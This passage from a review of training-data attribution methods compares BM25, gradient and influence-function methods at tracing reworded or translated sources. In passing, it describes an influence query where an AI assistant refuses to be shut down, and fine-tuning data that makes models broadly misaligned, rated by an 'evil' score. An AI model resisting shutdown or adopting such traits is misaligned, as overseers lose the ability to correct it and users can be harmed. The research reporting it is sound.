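Akyürek and colleagues computed the neural scores twice, once with pretraining checkpoints and once with fine-tuning checkpoints. The table gives MRR on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Pretraining checkpoints | Fine-tuning checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 62.4 | 48.6 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 60.6 | 64.3 |
| Both combined | 67.7 | 58.5 |
| BM25 (uses no model) | 77.6 | 77.6 |

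BM25 won even though the researchers had tuned the neural methods extensively and left BM25 at its default settings. The tuning mattered a great deal, since without normalised gradients TracIn's MRR with pretraining checkpoints fell by 33 points. Such a drop would be expected if a few texts with large gradients were filling the top ranks. BM25's lead was mostly at the very top of the list. Its recall@10 was 60.9, compared with 61.7 for the best combined score.

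Shared names explain much of BM25's success. TREx marks where the subject and object of a fact appear in a sentence, so a labelled source usually contains both names, however it words the relation. BM25's query also included the answer. FTRACE-TREx therefore tests heavy rewording of relations but very little rewording of names. A source that says "the Aloha State" for "Hawaii" would be unusual.

In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) measured how much BM25 depends on the remaining wording. They took 100 FTRACE-TREx queries and a pool of 10,000 training examples, and used a model to paraphrase the queries.

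| BM25 result | Original queries | Reworded queries |
|---|---|---|
| Top result is a source | 83% | 62% |
| Share of the top 10 that are sources | 66% | 48% |
| Share of all sources in the top 25 | 52% | 42% |

The facts, the corpus and the labels stayed the same, so the rewording caused the whole loss. The loss is substantial, but BM25 still ranked a true source first for most of the reworded queries.

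### Invented facts: the order reverses

For their second dataset, FTRACE-Synth, Akyürek and colleagues invented 5,000 entities, identified only by number. Each entity has four names, such as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" and "entity-IV". Each of the 37 relations has two wordings, such as "was born in" and "birth place is". The researchers connected the entities at random, so the model could not infer one fact from another. The model answered no queries correctly before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards.

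| Method | MRR | Share of the top 10 that are sources |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 100.0 | 99.5% |
| Hidden-state similarity | 99.6 | 97.1% |
| BM25 | 87.7 | 52.0% |

BM25's MRR looks respectable because MRR counts only the first hit, and each query had about 62 sources. If the names and wordings are spread evenly, about eight of those sources use both the query's name for the subject and its wording of the relation. BM25 gets a perfect score on a query if it ranks just one of them first. The last column shows how many of the other sources it missed.

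It is tempting to conclude that varied wording defeated BM25 and left the neural methods unharmed. But BM25's MRR was ten points higher on the invented facts than on the real ones. The order reversed because the neural methods improved even more, and varied wording can't have helped them do that. MRRs from different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but the other differences between the two datasets probably account for much of the change:

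- The invented facts were new to the model, so it could have learned them only from the fine-tuning examples.
- The labels were complete. TREx's labels are partly automatic, contain errors and mostly leave out sentences that only imply a fact.
- Each example consisted of two short template statements, where a TREx sentence can be long and cover several subjects.

A third dataset, with invented facts and fixed wording, would have separated the effect of the wording from the rest.

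The rewording also hurt BM25 more than the neural methods. BM25 split the text at spaces, so it treated "4-entity" and "entity-4" as unrelated words. mT5 breaks text into smaller pieces, and both names probably contain the same piece for "4". Only the switch between Arabic and Roman numerals removed the piece that identifies the entity. The near-perfect scores show that gradients and hidden states can link a few regular variants of a name after training on millions of examples, but they are weak evidence that either method would find a free paraphrase.

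### Measuring saturation

Akyürek and colleagues suspected that saturation hides the sources of real facts. If so, TracIn should do better with earlier checkpoints. For facts learned in fine-tuning, its MRR was higher with pretraining checkpoints (62.4) than with fine-tuning ones (48.6). But for facts learned in pretraining, its MRR was higher with fine-tuning checkpoints (64.2 versus 54.5), although the model should already have been saturated on those facts. The comparison therefore gives little support to the saturation explanation.

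Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested it more directly by changing the loss. They replaced the usual $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct next word, with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size:

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

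The usual loss multiplies each word's log-odds gradient by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that word. A word predicted with probability 0.98 therefore keeps 2% of its gradient, and a word predicted with probability 0.2 keeps 80%. In a sentence that taught the model Obama's birthplace, "Hawaii" may be the word it now predicts best, so the sentence's score depends mostly on words unrelated to the fact. The log-odds loss removes the factor $1-p$, which restores the contribution of "Hawaii".

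Yu and colleagues tried this on FTRACE-TREx. They deleted the highest-ranked training texts, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy dropped. A larger drop means the method had found more influential texts. With the new loss, the drop for *TRAK* (2023), an influence method that works with compressed gradients, rose from 8% to 40% when the most texts were deleted. The drop for EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, rose from 30% to 46%, and for the plain dot product of gradients from 7% to 23%. For EK-FAC and the dot product, also counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each text changed the results by at most six points. Most of the gain came from the new loss, so saturation had been keeping the methods from finding influential texts.

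### What nearest-neighbour probing matches

Akyürek and colleagues also compared the model's layers and found that both neural methods worked best at the embedding layer, the table of initial token vectors. TracIn's gradients there still depend on context, but the vectors used for hidden-state similarity do not, because the layer gives a token the same vector whatever words surround it. Averaging these vectors also discards word order, so hidden-state similarity becomes a softened form of word matching, in which related words count as partial matches. The researchers also concluded that much of the method's effectiveness came from lexical similarity.

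This weakens the case for using nearest-neighbour probing to find paraphrases. The method's best result on real facts, 64.3, doesn't show that a model's deeper layers group texts by meaning.

Rajani and colleagues did use the last layer, taking the vector of a marker at the start of the input, but they studied classifiers and never tested paraphrases. In one of their examples, BERT wrongly labelled a pair of sentences about a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt as a contradiction. The nearest training examples described boxers, a woman drinking from a bottle and someone with two dogs. They all mentioned colours, and their correct label was "contradiction". This helped show that the classifier had come to associate colour words with that label, but none of the neighbours meant the same as the test sentences. The deletion test also gave less impressive results as more examples were removed.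 Raising the share of deleted examples from 10% to 30% reduced the model's performance by another 6%, compared with 4% for random deletions.

Last-layer vectors have done badly in later tests of fact tracing. Yu and colleagues found them weak in every setting they tried. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) repeated the FTRACE-TREx test on a smaller scale with three newer models and looked at the top 50 results for each query. Last-layer similarity found 12% to 45% of the sources, depending on the model, while BM25 found 78% to 87%. These results give little reason to trust nearest neighbours to find a reworded source, though they can reveal what a classifier has learned to group together.

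### Larger pools and a language model as judge

TracIn scored much lower when other researchers tested it on FTRACE-TREx with larger pools. In *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) reported an MRR of 17 out of 100 with 15,000 candidates and 15 with 20,000. They imposed a time limit and used the gradients of a single layer, so the larger pools aren't the only cause. Their own method reverses the calculation by adjusting the model on the query and measuring how the loss on each training text changes. It is faster but still reached only 21 and 19.

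In Chen and colleagues' 10,000-example pool, TracIn's top result was a true source for 19% of queries. TracIn often returned sentences that shared only the hidden word with the query. For "Comptroller of Maryland is a legal term in ___", the second result was a list of states where something is found, with "Maryland" as the hidden word.

FASTTRACK, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, replaces similarity scores with a language model's judgement:

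1. An embedding model converts the training texts into vectors, and an algorithm sorts them into clusters of at most about 100 texts.
2. GPT-4 writes five to ten key phrases for each cluster.
3. A program selects the clusters whose key phrases resemble the query.
4. GPT-4 reads the texts in those clusters, 15 at a time, and decides whether each one supports the query.

On FTRACE-TREx, 81% of the texts that FASTTRACK returned were sources, and it found 69% of all sources. The paper gives the same two figures for reworded queries. FASTTRACK's F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.72, compared with 0.40 for BM25 and 0.02 for TracIn. On VitaminC, a dataset in which some passages support a claim and others contradict it in similar words, FASTTRACK's F1 score was 0.91 and BM25's was 0.55.

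FASTTRACK still misses some paraphrases. A cluster whose key phrases don't match the query never reaches GPT-4, and this filtering alone limited the share of sources found to 83%. GPT-4 also rejected a passage about Taiwan's premier because it failed to match that title to "President of the Executive Yuan", another name for the same office. A newer model might well match the two. A more basic limitation is that FASTTRACK never examines the model that produced the answer, so it can find passages that support the answer but can't show which ones caused it.

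### Swapped entities in DATE-LM

Jiao and colleagues argue that FTRACE-TREx favours BM25 because the benchmark's sources resemble its queries too closely. They describe their alternative as a form of paraphrasing that breaks the lexical overlap, but it replaces entities and so changes the facts. For each of 20 entities, they altered half of the training examples in which that entity was the answer. One altered example states that the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada instead of Italy. If the model then outputs that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, the task is to find the altered examples that caused the error.

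The cheese example doesn't state anything about Ferrero and shares only the false answer with the query. A method that succeeds has therefore found the cause of a mistaken habit, and the result isn't evidence about paraphrases. The cosine of gradients found between 49% and 63% of the altered examples in its top 50 results, and BM25 found between 24% and 31%. The choice of gradient score mattered as much as the choice between gradients and words. On Llama 3.1-8B, the largest model, the plain dot product of gradients found only 23%, fewer than BM25.

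DATE-LM's retraining tests show that the FTRACE-TREx labels are a poor guide to which texts cause a model's answers. On Llama 3.1-8B, LESS, a variant of gradient cosine, placed under 4% of the labelled sources in its top 50. Yet after Jiao and colleagues deleted LESS's top ten texts and retrained the model, it answered 29% of the queries correctly, compared with 39% after they deleted BM25's top ten. *TRAK* reports a similar result with a small version of mT5. Deleting the texts that TRAK ranked highest changed the model's answers considerably, whereas deleting those BM25 ranked highest, or even the labelled sources, did not. Gradient methods that score poorly on the FTRACE-TREx labels may therefore still find texts that influenced the model.

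### Changing one property at a time

BM25 wins on FTRACE-TREx and loses on DATE-LM, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell why. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called CATT to vary one property at a time. In its main task, they taught Qwen3.5-4B invented functions that always return the same value. The training documents describe each function in varied ways and never use the phrasing of the queries, such as "The output of f(67) is".

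Each method's score was the share of a function's $N$ documents that appeared in its top $N$ results. As the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Scores should fall this way if restatements make each other redundant. When the researchers then added irrelevant documents that copied the phrasing of the queries, TRAK's score dropped to almost zero.

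The gradients still contained the signal. In the setting with 50 documents per function and the misleading extras, the plain dot product scored 0.01. Switching to the log-odds loss raised this to 0.35, and then counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 1.00. Most of a document's tokens have nothing to do with the fact, and averaging over all of them had obscured the few that do. However, someone has to choose how many tokens to count, and outside a benchmark there are no known sources to help with the choice.

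BM25 did well throughout CATT because every document about a function contains that function's unique name. Yu and colleagues regard this as a weakness of their benchmark and call for datasets in which shared words are not a shortcut. Such a dataset would need to replace names with descriptions, such as "the Aloha State" for Hawaii. Of these benchmarks, only FTRACE-Synth systematically varies the names, by rearranging and converting numbers.

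## Reordered and translated sentences: influence functions in models up to 52 billion parameters

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined what four Anthropic models had learned in pretraining, whereas the benchmarks with planted facts fine-tune a model on texts chosen for the test. The models had about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Nobody had previously applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million. The researchers also wrote their own training sentences, varied the wording, and measured how the influence scores changed. Even the 52-billion-parameter model was far smaller than the largest models of 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but few other studies test rewording so directly.

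### Approximating the inverse Hessian

To approximate the inverse Hessian, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, the refinement of K-FAC. Both methods start from two tables for each layer. With $x$ for the layer's input vector at a token and $\delta$ for its error vector, the tables are the averages $A=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$ and $S=\mathbb E[\delta\delta^\top]$. They record how the entries of the inputs vary together, and how the entries of the errors do. K-FAC assumes that inputs and errors are independent of each other, and calculates the layer's curvature from the two tables alone. EK-FAC adds a measurement:

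1. Find the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, which are the directions along which the inputs, or the errors, vary independently.
2. Pair every input direction with every error direction. Each pair defines one direction $k$ in the space of the layer's parameters.
3. Measure the average squared gradient along each direction, $\Lambda_k$, using gradients summed over all the tokens in a text.

The influence score then adds up the contributions of all the directions, where $g_k$ is the part of a text's gradient that lies along direction $k$:

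$$\mathcal I(z,q)\approx\sum_k\frac{g_k(q)\,g_k(z)}{\Lambda_k+\lambda}$$

The small constant $\lambda$ prevents a direction with almost no curvature from dominating the sum. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, EK-FAC needs about 300 million numbers, whereas the full Hessian would have $10^{16}$ entries because the layer has 100 million parameters.

A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the training text would raise the completion's log-probability by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. More precisely, EK-FAC estimates how the finished model would shift if it learned the extra text while its parameters, and its predictions on other training data, stayed as close as possible to what they were. This is a more local effect than that of retraining. On the 810-million-parameter model, the scores matched a direct calculation of this local effect about as well as a much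 slower standard method did, and better than plain gradient similarity did. The researchers didn't test whether the scores matched the effect of retraining from scratch.

They computed influence only through the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the model's parameters. This leaves out the table of token vectors, where texts with no tokens in common can't score above zero, so the results lack one built-in bias toward shared words.

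### Choosing which texts to score

EK-FAC makes the inverse Hessian tractable, but the researchers still had to compute a gradient for every candidate text. They first filtered the texts with TF-IDF, in a version close to BM25, and kept the 10,000 highest-scoring texts for each query. They expected relevant texts to share at least some tokens with the query. But the filter hid the cases that interested them most, in which a model had generalised between texts with few words in common. In *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, a talk about the project, Grosse (2023) called the approach "unworkable" because it added too much bias.

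Their second approach, query batching, works because a training text's gradient is the same for every query. They compressed the query gradients enough to hold about 50 in memory, then computed each training gradient once and compared it with all of them. To decide how many texts to scan, they estimated how large a random sample would need to be to contain ten texts as influential as the filter's top ten. For most queries, this was about 5 million texts, so they scanned at least 10 million, or roughly 5 billion tokens. That was still a fraction of the training data, so a missing paraphrase might have been outside the sample.

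They kept using the filtered lists to look for memorised text because they reasoned that even a substantially reworded passage would probably share many tokens with its source. Apart from famous quotations and similar passages, they found no clear case of a model copying a sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph. This is good evidence against verbatim copying and light paraphrase, but weaker evidence against heavy paraphrase, because the filter might have excluded the source of a heavily reworded passage.

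As a check, they ran an unfiltered scan for six famous passages, and the top results always contained the exact words. The scores varied widely. For the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, a text containing the exact line scored only 0.009 on the largest model, enough to raise the completion's probability by about 0.9%. On the same model, a passage about average numbers of friends scored 0.081 for a word problem about selling clips. The model had probably seen Tolstoy's line so often that one more copy made little difference.

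### Rewording a sentence and reversing it

For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", the top search results mentioned the office before the name. To test whether this order mattered, Grosse and colleagues ran controlled tests with an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They scored a range of training sentences against a query with the name as its completion.

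| Training sentence | Influence on the query |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the same meaning and the name last | almost as high as for an exact copy |
| The name removed | close to zero |
| The meaning changed | reduced |
| Irrelevant | close to zero |
| Reversed: "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" | much lower, but above zero |
| Reversed, with the description removed | about the same as for the full reversed sentence |

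The last two rows show that removing the description from the reversed sentence made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name, not the fact. A second invented fact, that a substance called gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium, gave the same pattern. In his talk, Grosse showed results for three model sizes and said that the scores "hardly change" when the wording changes but the order stays the same.

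So influence functions can detect a paraphrase, at least under these conditions. But every rewording kept the answer's exact name, so the test didn't include changes like replacing "Hawaii" with "the Aloha State". The researchers also scored single sentences without ranking them against a corpus, so a reworded source could still rank low in a real search.

### Why the model may learn only one direction

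A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A. The loss on that sentence does not reward the model for making A more likely after B, even though "B is A" follows logically.

The gradient formula for a single layer, which multiplies the similarity of two tokens' inputs by the similarity of their errors, leads to the same conclusion. In the Astrobia query, the model has to predict the name from the description. A paraphrase in the same order requires nearly the same prediction, so both similarities can be high. In the reversed sentence, the model has to predict the description from the name, so tokens whose inputs resemble the query's have different errors, and vice versa. Both sentences still require predicting "Pfaff" after "Zorald", which may be why the name alone scored as much as the whole reversed sentence.

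Grosse and colleagues explain the effect by noting that a model's lower layers represent the words in the input, while its upper layers predict the next words. Updating what the lower layers represent about George Washington therefore doesn't directly change how the upper layers predict his name. They also warn that a model might learn to generalise across word orders in ways that influence functions can't detect.

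Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all with the name and description in the same order. They then asked questions with new wording. When the training sentences gave the description first, the largest model named the right person from the description 96.7% of the time, but described the person correctly from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences gave the name first, it described the person correctly from the name 50.0% of the time and never named the right person from the description (0.0%). In this last test, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

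This strongly supports the influence results. The model could use a fact in new wording but not in the opposite order, so a near-zero score for a reversed sentence can accurately describe the model. But the evidence comes from GPT-3 and Llama-1, and doesn't show that the effect is equally strong in current models. The effect also depends on how a model learns. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) found no such failure in BERT, which reads the words on both sides of a gap.

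Swapping two phrases doesn't always produce a valid paraphrase. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs the proper inverse of the relation. The inverse of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise".

BM25, the oldest method, may be the best at attributing reversed sentences. "Hawaii is the birthplace of Barack Obama" means the same as the query "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" and shares most of its content words, so BM25 would probably rank it high, while an influence function might rank it near the bottom. A rights holder looking for copies of the fact would therefore do better with BM25. But an engineer who deleted only the reversed sentences might find that the model still completed the query just as well.

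### Translated queries and translated texts

A translation keeps a text's meaning but replaces nearly all its words. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English texts for each of two English queries, one in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and one stating that water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same English texts against the translations.

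On the 810-million-parameter model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with each larger model. Grosse reports that for the shutdown query, the English texts influenced the translations as strongly as they influenced the original on the 52-billion-parameter model. This is the best evidence in the study that gradients can link texts with few words in common, though it comes from only two queries and twenty texts per model.

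The order effect also appeared in translation. For a query that gives an English passage and then its Mandarin translation, most of the top 100 texts also had the English first. The researchers swapped the order of the two languages in these texts without changing their content. In the example they print from the largest model, the swap lowered the influence score from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so the English added very little when it came second. The researchers describe the typical reduction as at least tenfold, but in this example it is about fourfold.

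### Wording or meaning?

Later papers describe these findings in nearly opposite ways, each of which fits part of the results. Sindlinger and colleagues write that Grosse and colleagues found a signal driven by surface features rather than semantic content. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites the same work as showing that larger models rely on training data more abstractly related to the output.

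| Query | Top texts, 810 million parameters | Top texts, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant refuses shutdown | share short phrases such as "continue existing" | an AI pleads with its crew, and a man struggles to survive in a desert |
| Word problem about selling clips | a lawsuit about elevator clips | worked mathematics |
| Search code with its variable names disguised | repeated letters A, B and C | the same algorithm in another programming language |
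| How people measure inflation | names the Consumer Price Index | names the Consumer Price Index |
| Translated into Korean or Turkish | English texts have almost no influence | English texts have substantial influence |

For complex queries, the smallest model's results mostly shared words with the query, and the largest model's shared its themes. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) also presents this change with model size as the most striking trend. Sindlinger and colleagues' summary therefore applies to the small model but not the large one. Simple facts are an exception, because the top 100 texts often contained the answer at every model size. Word order mattered in the larger models too.

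The comparison uses a small number of chosen queries, and the displayed texts weren't always the top results. The researchers skipped texts whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They didn't know whether this influence was real or an error in the method, so the published lists may understate how much shared words matter. In a separate check, paid readers judged most of the top texts for seven queries to be relevant.

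A text with a related meaning may also not be a paraphrase. When Grosse and colleagues restricted the calculation to the middle third of the largest model's layers, the results became more abstract. For the inflation query, the top text discussed consumer confidence, personal income and the trade deficit but never mentioned the Consumer Price Index. The top text named the index when they used only the upper or lower third. Using the middle layers, which seemed promising for finding paraphrases, might therefore produce more texts on the right topic but fewer that state the fact.

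### Shared procedures without shared answers

Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they scored 5 million pretraining documents against 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope between two points, and solving linear equations.

For the factual questions, they found the answer in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of queries with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, they almost never found it there, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these questions tended to show a method. For most slope questions, the top 100 documents included several explanations of how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation. A document that influenced one slope question was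 also likely to influence another with different numbers, whereas the influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to another.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying procedures rather than retrieving answers. The documents ranked most influential neither paraphrase the questions nor entail the answers. If a model can solve a problem because it has seen the method many times, a reworded copy of the problem may add little, and an influence ranking might place it below a page of code.

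The difference between 55% and 30% is harder to interpret. The two models shared only 16 of the 40 factual questions, and each got half of its questions wrong. The 5 million documents were also a small sample of the pretraining data, so the passage that taught a fact was probably often missing. These figures don't measure how often EK-FAC finds a source when the sample contains it.

### Replacing the query with a concept

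Concept Influence, the alternative that Kowal and colleagues propose to scoring against a single string, measures how training on a text $z$ would change the strength of a trait when the model processes a test input $x$. With $v$ for the trait's direction in the hidden states, the score is

$$\mathcal I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a_\ell(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $a_\ell(x)$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$. The formula still includes the test input, but it no longer targets the exact words of an answer.

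They also derived two simpler scores. Projection Difference measures the difference along $v$ between the hidden states for the training answer and for the model's own answer to the same prompt. Vector Filter is the dot product of $v$ with the training text's hidden state, so it is much like embedding similarity with a concept as the query. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions, 1,170 with Concept Influence, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter. The first two figures exclude the time to prepare the inverse Hessian.

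In their main experiments, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on data that can make a model behave badly well beyond the subject of the data. They used four datasets: strange opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and faulty solutions to mathematics problems. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmless. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained the model and had another language model rate how evil its answers were from 0 to 100.

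Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on all the insecure code gave a score of about 1, while training on only the most influential examples gave a score roughly ten times higher. The simpler methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics data.

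The next experiment used real conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English data raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The best result came from fine-tuning on the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest, which gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions at very small data fractions, though within the margin of error, and better above 10%. On this task, computing gradients had no advantage over a simple dot product.

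The evidence that wording was the problem is weaker. In one example, a model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, whereas Concept Influence pointed to data about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories. Kowal and colleagues note that the top concept scored nearly 2,000 times higher with their method, but the ratio means little because one score measures a change in loss and the other a change in a hidden state.

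None of these experiments measured word overlap or tested whether a reworded source moves up the ranking. Concept Influence may have done better simply because a trait better describes what the researchers wanted to remove. With Grosse and colleagues' largest model, a single query also returned texts that shared few words with it, so searching from a single query doesn't inevitably favor similar wording. A direct test would plant a source text, have someone rewrite it, and count how often each method finds the original.

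## Searching for the original of a rewritten text: two direct tests

Researchers can test an attribution method by rewriting a training text and using the rewrite as the query, because they then know which text the method should find. Two studies do this. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues) ranked about 320,000 training texts for each rewrite, while *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) ranked five. Their results seem to conflict, but differences between the rewrites explain why.

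### Three passages and a large pool

Wang and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on a version of the Pile, a public text collection, with the copyrighted material removed. They picked three training passages: part of a Wikipedia article about the band OAG, part of a CNN article about Obama's election, and a paragraph from a Princeton web page about the chemists Haber and Bosch. They used GPT-4 to turn each passage into queries at four distances from the original.

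Their own method, In-Run Data Shapley, computes its scores while the model trains. At each step it compares the query's gradient with the gradients of the 16 texts in the current batch. The first-order version is the ideal form of TracIn, and the second-order version subtracts the correction for similar texts in the same batch:

$$\phi_t(z,q)=\eta_t\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,\nabla L(z)^\top H_q\sum_{z'\in B_t}\nabla L(z')$$

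Here $B_t$ is the batch and $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query's loss. Both versions require the query before training starts, unless someone saves checkpoints and approximates the scores afterwards.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues ranked the texts with BM25 and with an influence function. They computed the influence function using only the last linear layers of the finished model. The table gives the average rank of the original passage, where 1 is best.

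| GPT-4's query | Data Shapley (first order) | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the passage word for word | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Paraphrase" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Significant paraphrase" | 32.3 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| "Similar topic" | 145.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

The second-order version gave almost the same ranks, 32 and 141.6 in the last two rows. The correction may have made little difference because a batch of 16 texts from such a large collection will rarely contain two that teach the same thing.

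The prompts in the appendix explain the third row, which is surprising because BM25 should suffer most from rewording. To get a "significant paraphrase", the researchers asked GPT-4 to make its first paraphrase look less like the original and said it could freely modify the sentences. They didn't ask it to replace names or unusual terms, and it mostly kept them. The rewritten OAG passage still contains the band's name, the full Malay name of an arts academy, the musicians' names, three song titles and the word "aslinatif", which the band's singer uses for its style. The CNN rewrite repeats a newspaper headline in full. The rewrite about Haber and Bosch keeps BASF, coal tar dyes and the years of both Nobel Prizes.

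A word like "aslinatif" may appear in only one of the 320,000 texts, in which case BM25 can find the original almost from that word alone. By the definition used so far, these rewrites are closer to light paraphrases than to heavy ones. The row therefore shows that BM25 does better than two gradient methods when the rewrite keeps such distinctive words, but not how the methods would compare without them.

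The gradient methods did reasonably well, since a rank of 32 out of 320,000 is in the top 0.01%, although a person who reads only the first ten results would miss the passage. It is also unclear how typical the figure is. The averages cover three sets of queries, and each number in the table is consistent with an average of three whole-number ranks. An average of 32.3 could come from ranks of 1, 1 and 95, which would mean that one rewrite defeated the method, or from 32, 32 and 33, which would mean that all of them made it slightly worse.

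GPT-2's small size is another reason for caution. Grosse and colleagues found that the influential texts for their smallest model mostly shared words with the query. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) estimates influence differently and also reports that the top texts for small models had many tokens in common with the query. So the names in GPT-4's rewrites may have helped the gradient methods as well as BM25.

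### A similar topic is not a paraphrase

In the last row, BM25 ranks the original below 20,000th place, while Data Shapley still ranks it near 146th. But these queries do not restate the originals. For the passage about the band OAG, GPT-4 wrote a story about Elena, a classical violinist who joins a jazz band. Nothing in the story is true of OAG. A fact-checker would want the OAG passage ranked low for this query, so BM25's rank of 20,917 isn't an error in a search for paraphrases.

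The three queries also differ from one another. The one based on the CNN article is an essay about same-sex marriage that copies the article's structure. Both begin with "The morning after", go on to what The New York Times "declared", and move from newspaper headlines to tears of joy to an opponent's concession. The query shares a good deal of wording with its source, though it describes a different event.

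In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a benchmark that distinguishes texts that support a response from texts that only share its topic. They further trained nine language models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and variants of them. Both the original article and its paraphrases count as correct sources. "Anti-documents" count as wrong; they keep the article's subject and much of its wording but remove or change the facts a question asks about. The strongest of eleven text-matching baselines placed a correct source in the top ten for 37.3% of responses on average. Combining embedding similarity with evidence from the model's hidden states raised this to 42.3%, and a ranker trained to reject anti-documents reached 52.2%. Because finding the original article also counts as success, these results don't show how well any method finds paraphrases. Li and colleagues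 also did not test gradient methods. Still, the low baseline suggests that a text on the right topic can often displace the one with the answer.

Gradient scores are not reliably better than word matching at finding related texts either. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took random texts from each of 16 parts of the Pile, such as patents, court documents and GitHub code. They measured how heavily each method's top 1,000 results leaned towards texts from the same part. BM25 did better than both versions of Data Shapley on 11 of the 16 parts. Data Shapley had a clear lead on code, scientific papers and the proceedings of the European Parliament.

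### What the ranks imply for copyright

Courts and companies mostly worry about outputs that copy training text nearly word for word. Wang and colleagues state on their project page that contribution does not require memorization. In the paper, they use the violinist story to argue that the original can contribute a great deal to a text that doesn't resemble it, and that "some data owners should receive a certain royalty share" for such outputs.

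That underlying claim is very plausible, because a language model learns grammar, facts and style from texts it never repeats. The argument from that claim to royalties is much weaker.

GPT-4 wrote the story, and the score estimates how much the OAG passage helped GPT-2 predict it. A passage might well have a similar effect on a story that GPT-2 wrote itself, but the experiment didn't test this.

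A royalty also depends on the size of a contribution, which a rank doesn't measure. Data Shapley could measure it, since the scores of all training texts add up to the total fall in the query's loss. The passage's rank of 145.6 is compatible with a 1% share of that fall, which might justify a royalty, or a share of one millionth, for which the royalty would be worth less than the cost of processing it.

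The experiment also lacks a control for topic. Suppose that 320 of the 320,000 texts are about musicians, and that all of them help equally with a story about a musician. They would fill the first 320 places in random order, each with an expected rank of about 160. The OAG passage's rank would then reflect only its topic. To test this, the researchers could have compared it with other passages about musicians. Without that comparison, the result supports paying everyone who wrote about musicians at least as well as it supports paying this passage's author. Copyright generally protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so it would be hard to base a legal claim on topic alone.

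Experiments with paraphrased training data give better evidence that a model can learn content without its original wording. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) examines tests for whether a particular text was in a model's training data. These tests failed when the training data had been paraphrased, but the models still learned the content. Language models acting as judges gave a model's answers an average score of 47.8 before fine-tuning, 49.5 after fine-tuning on the original texts and 52.8 after fine-tuning on paraphrases. The score was 49.1 with a second version of the paraphrasing procedure. The gains are small and such judges are noisy, but there is no sign that paraphrasing stopped the models from learning. If such a test doesn't detect an article, the rights holder therefore can't conclude that the model learned nothing from it.

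### Removing the names

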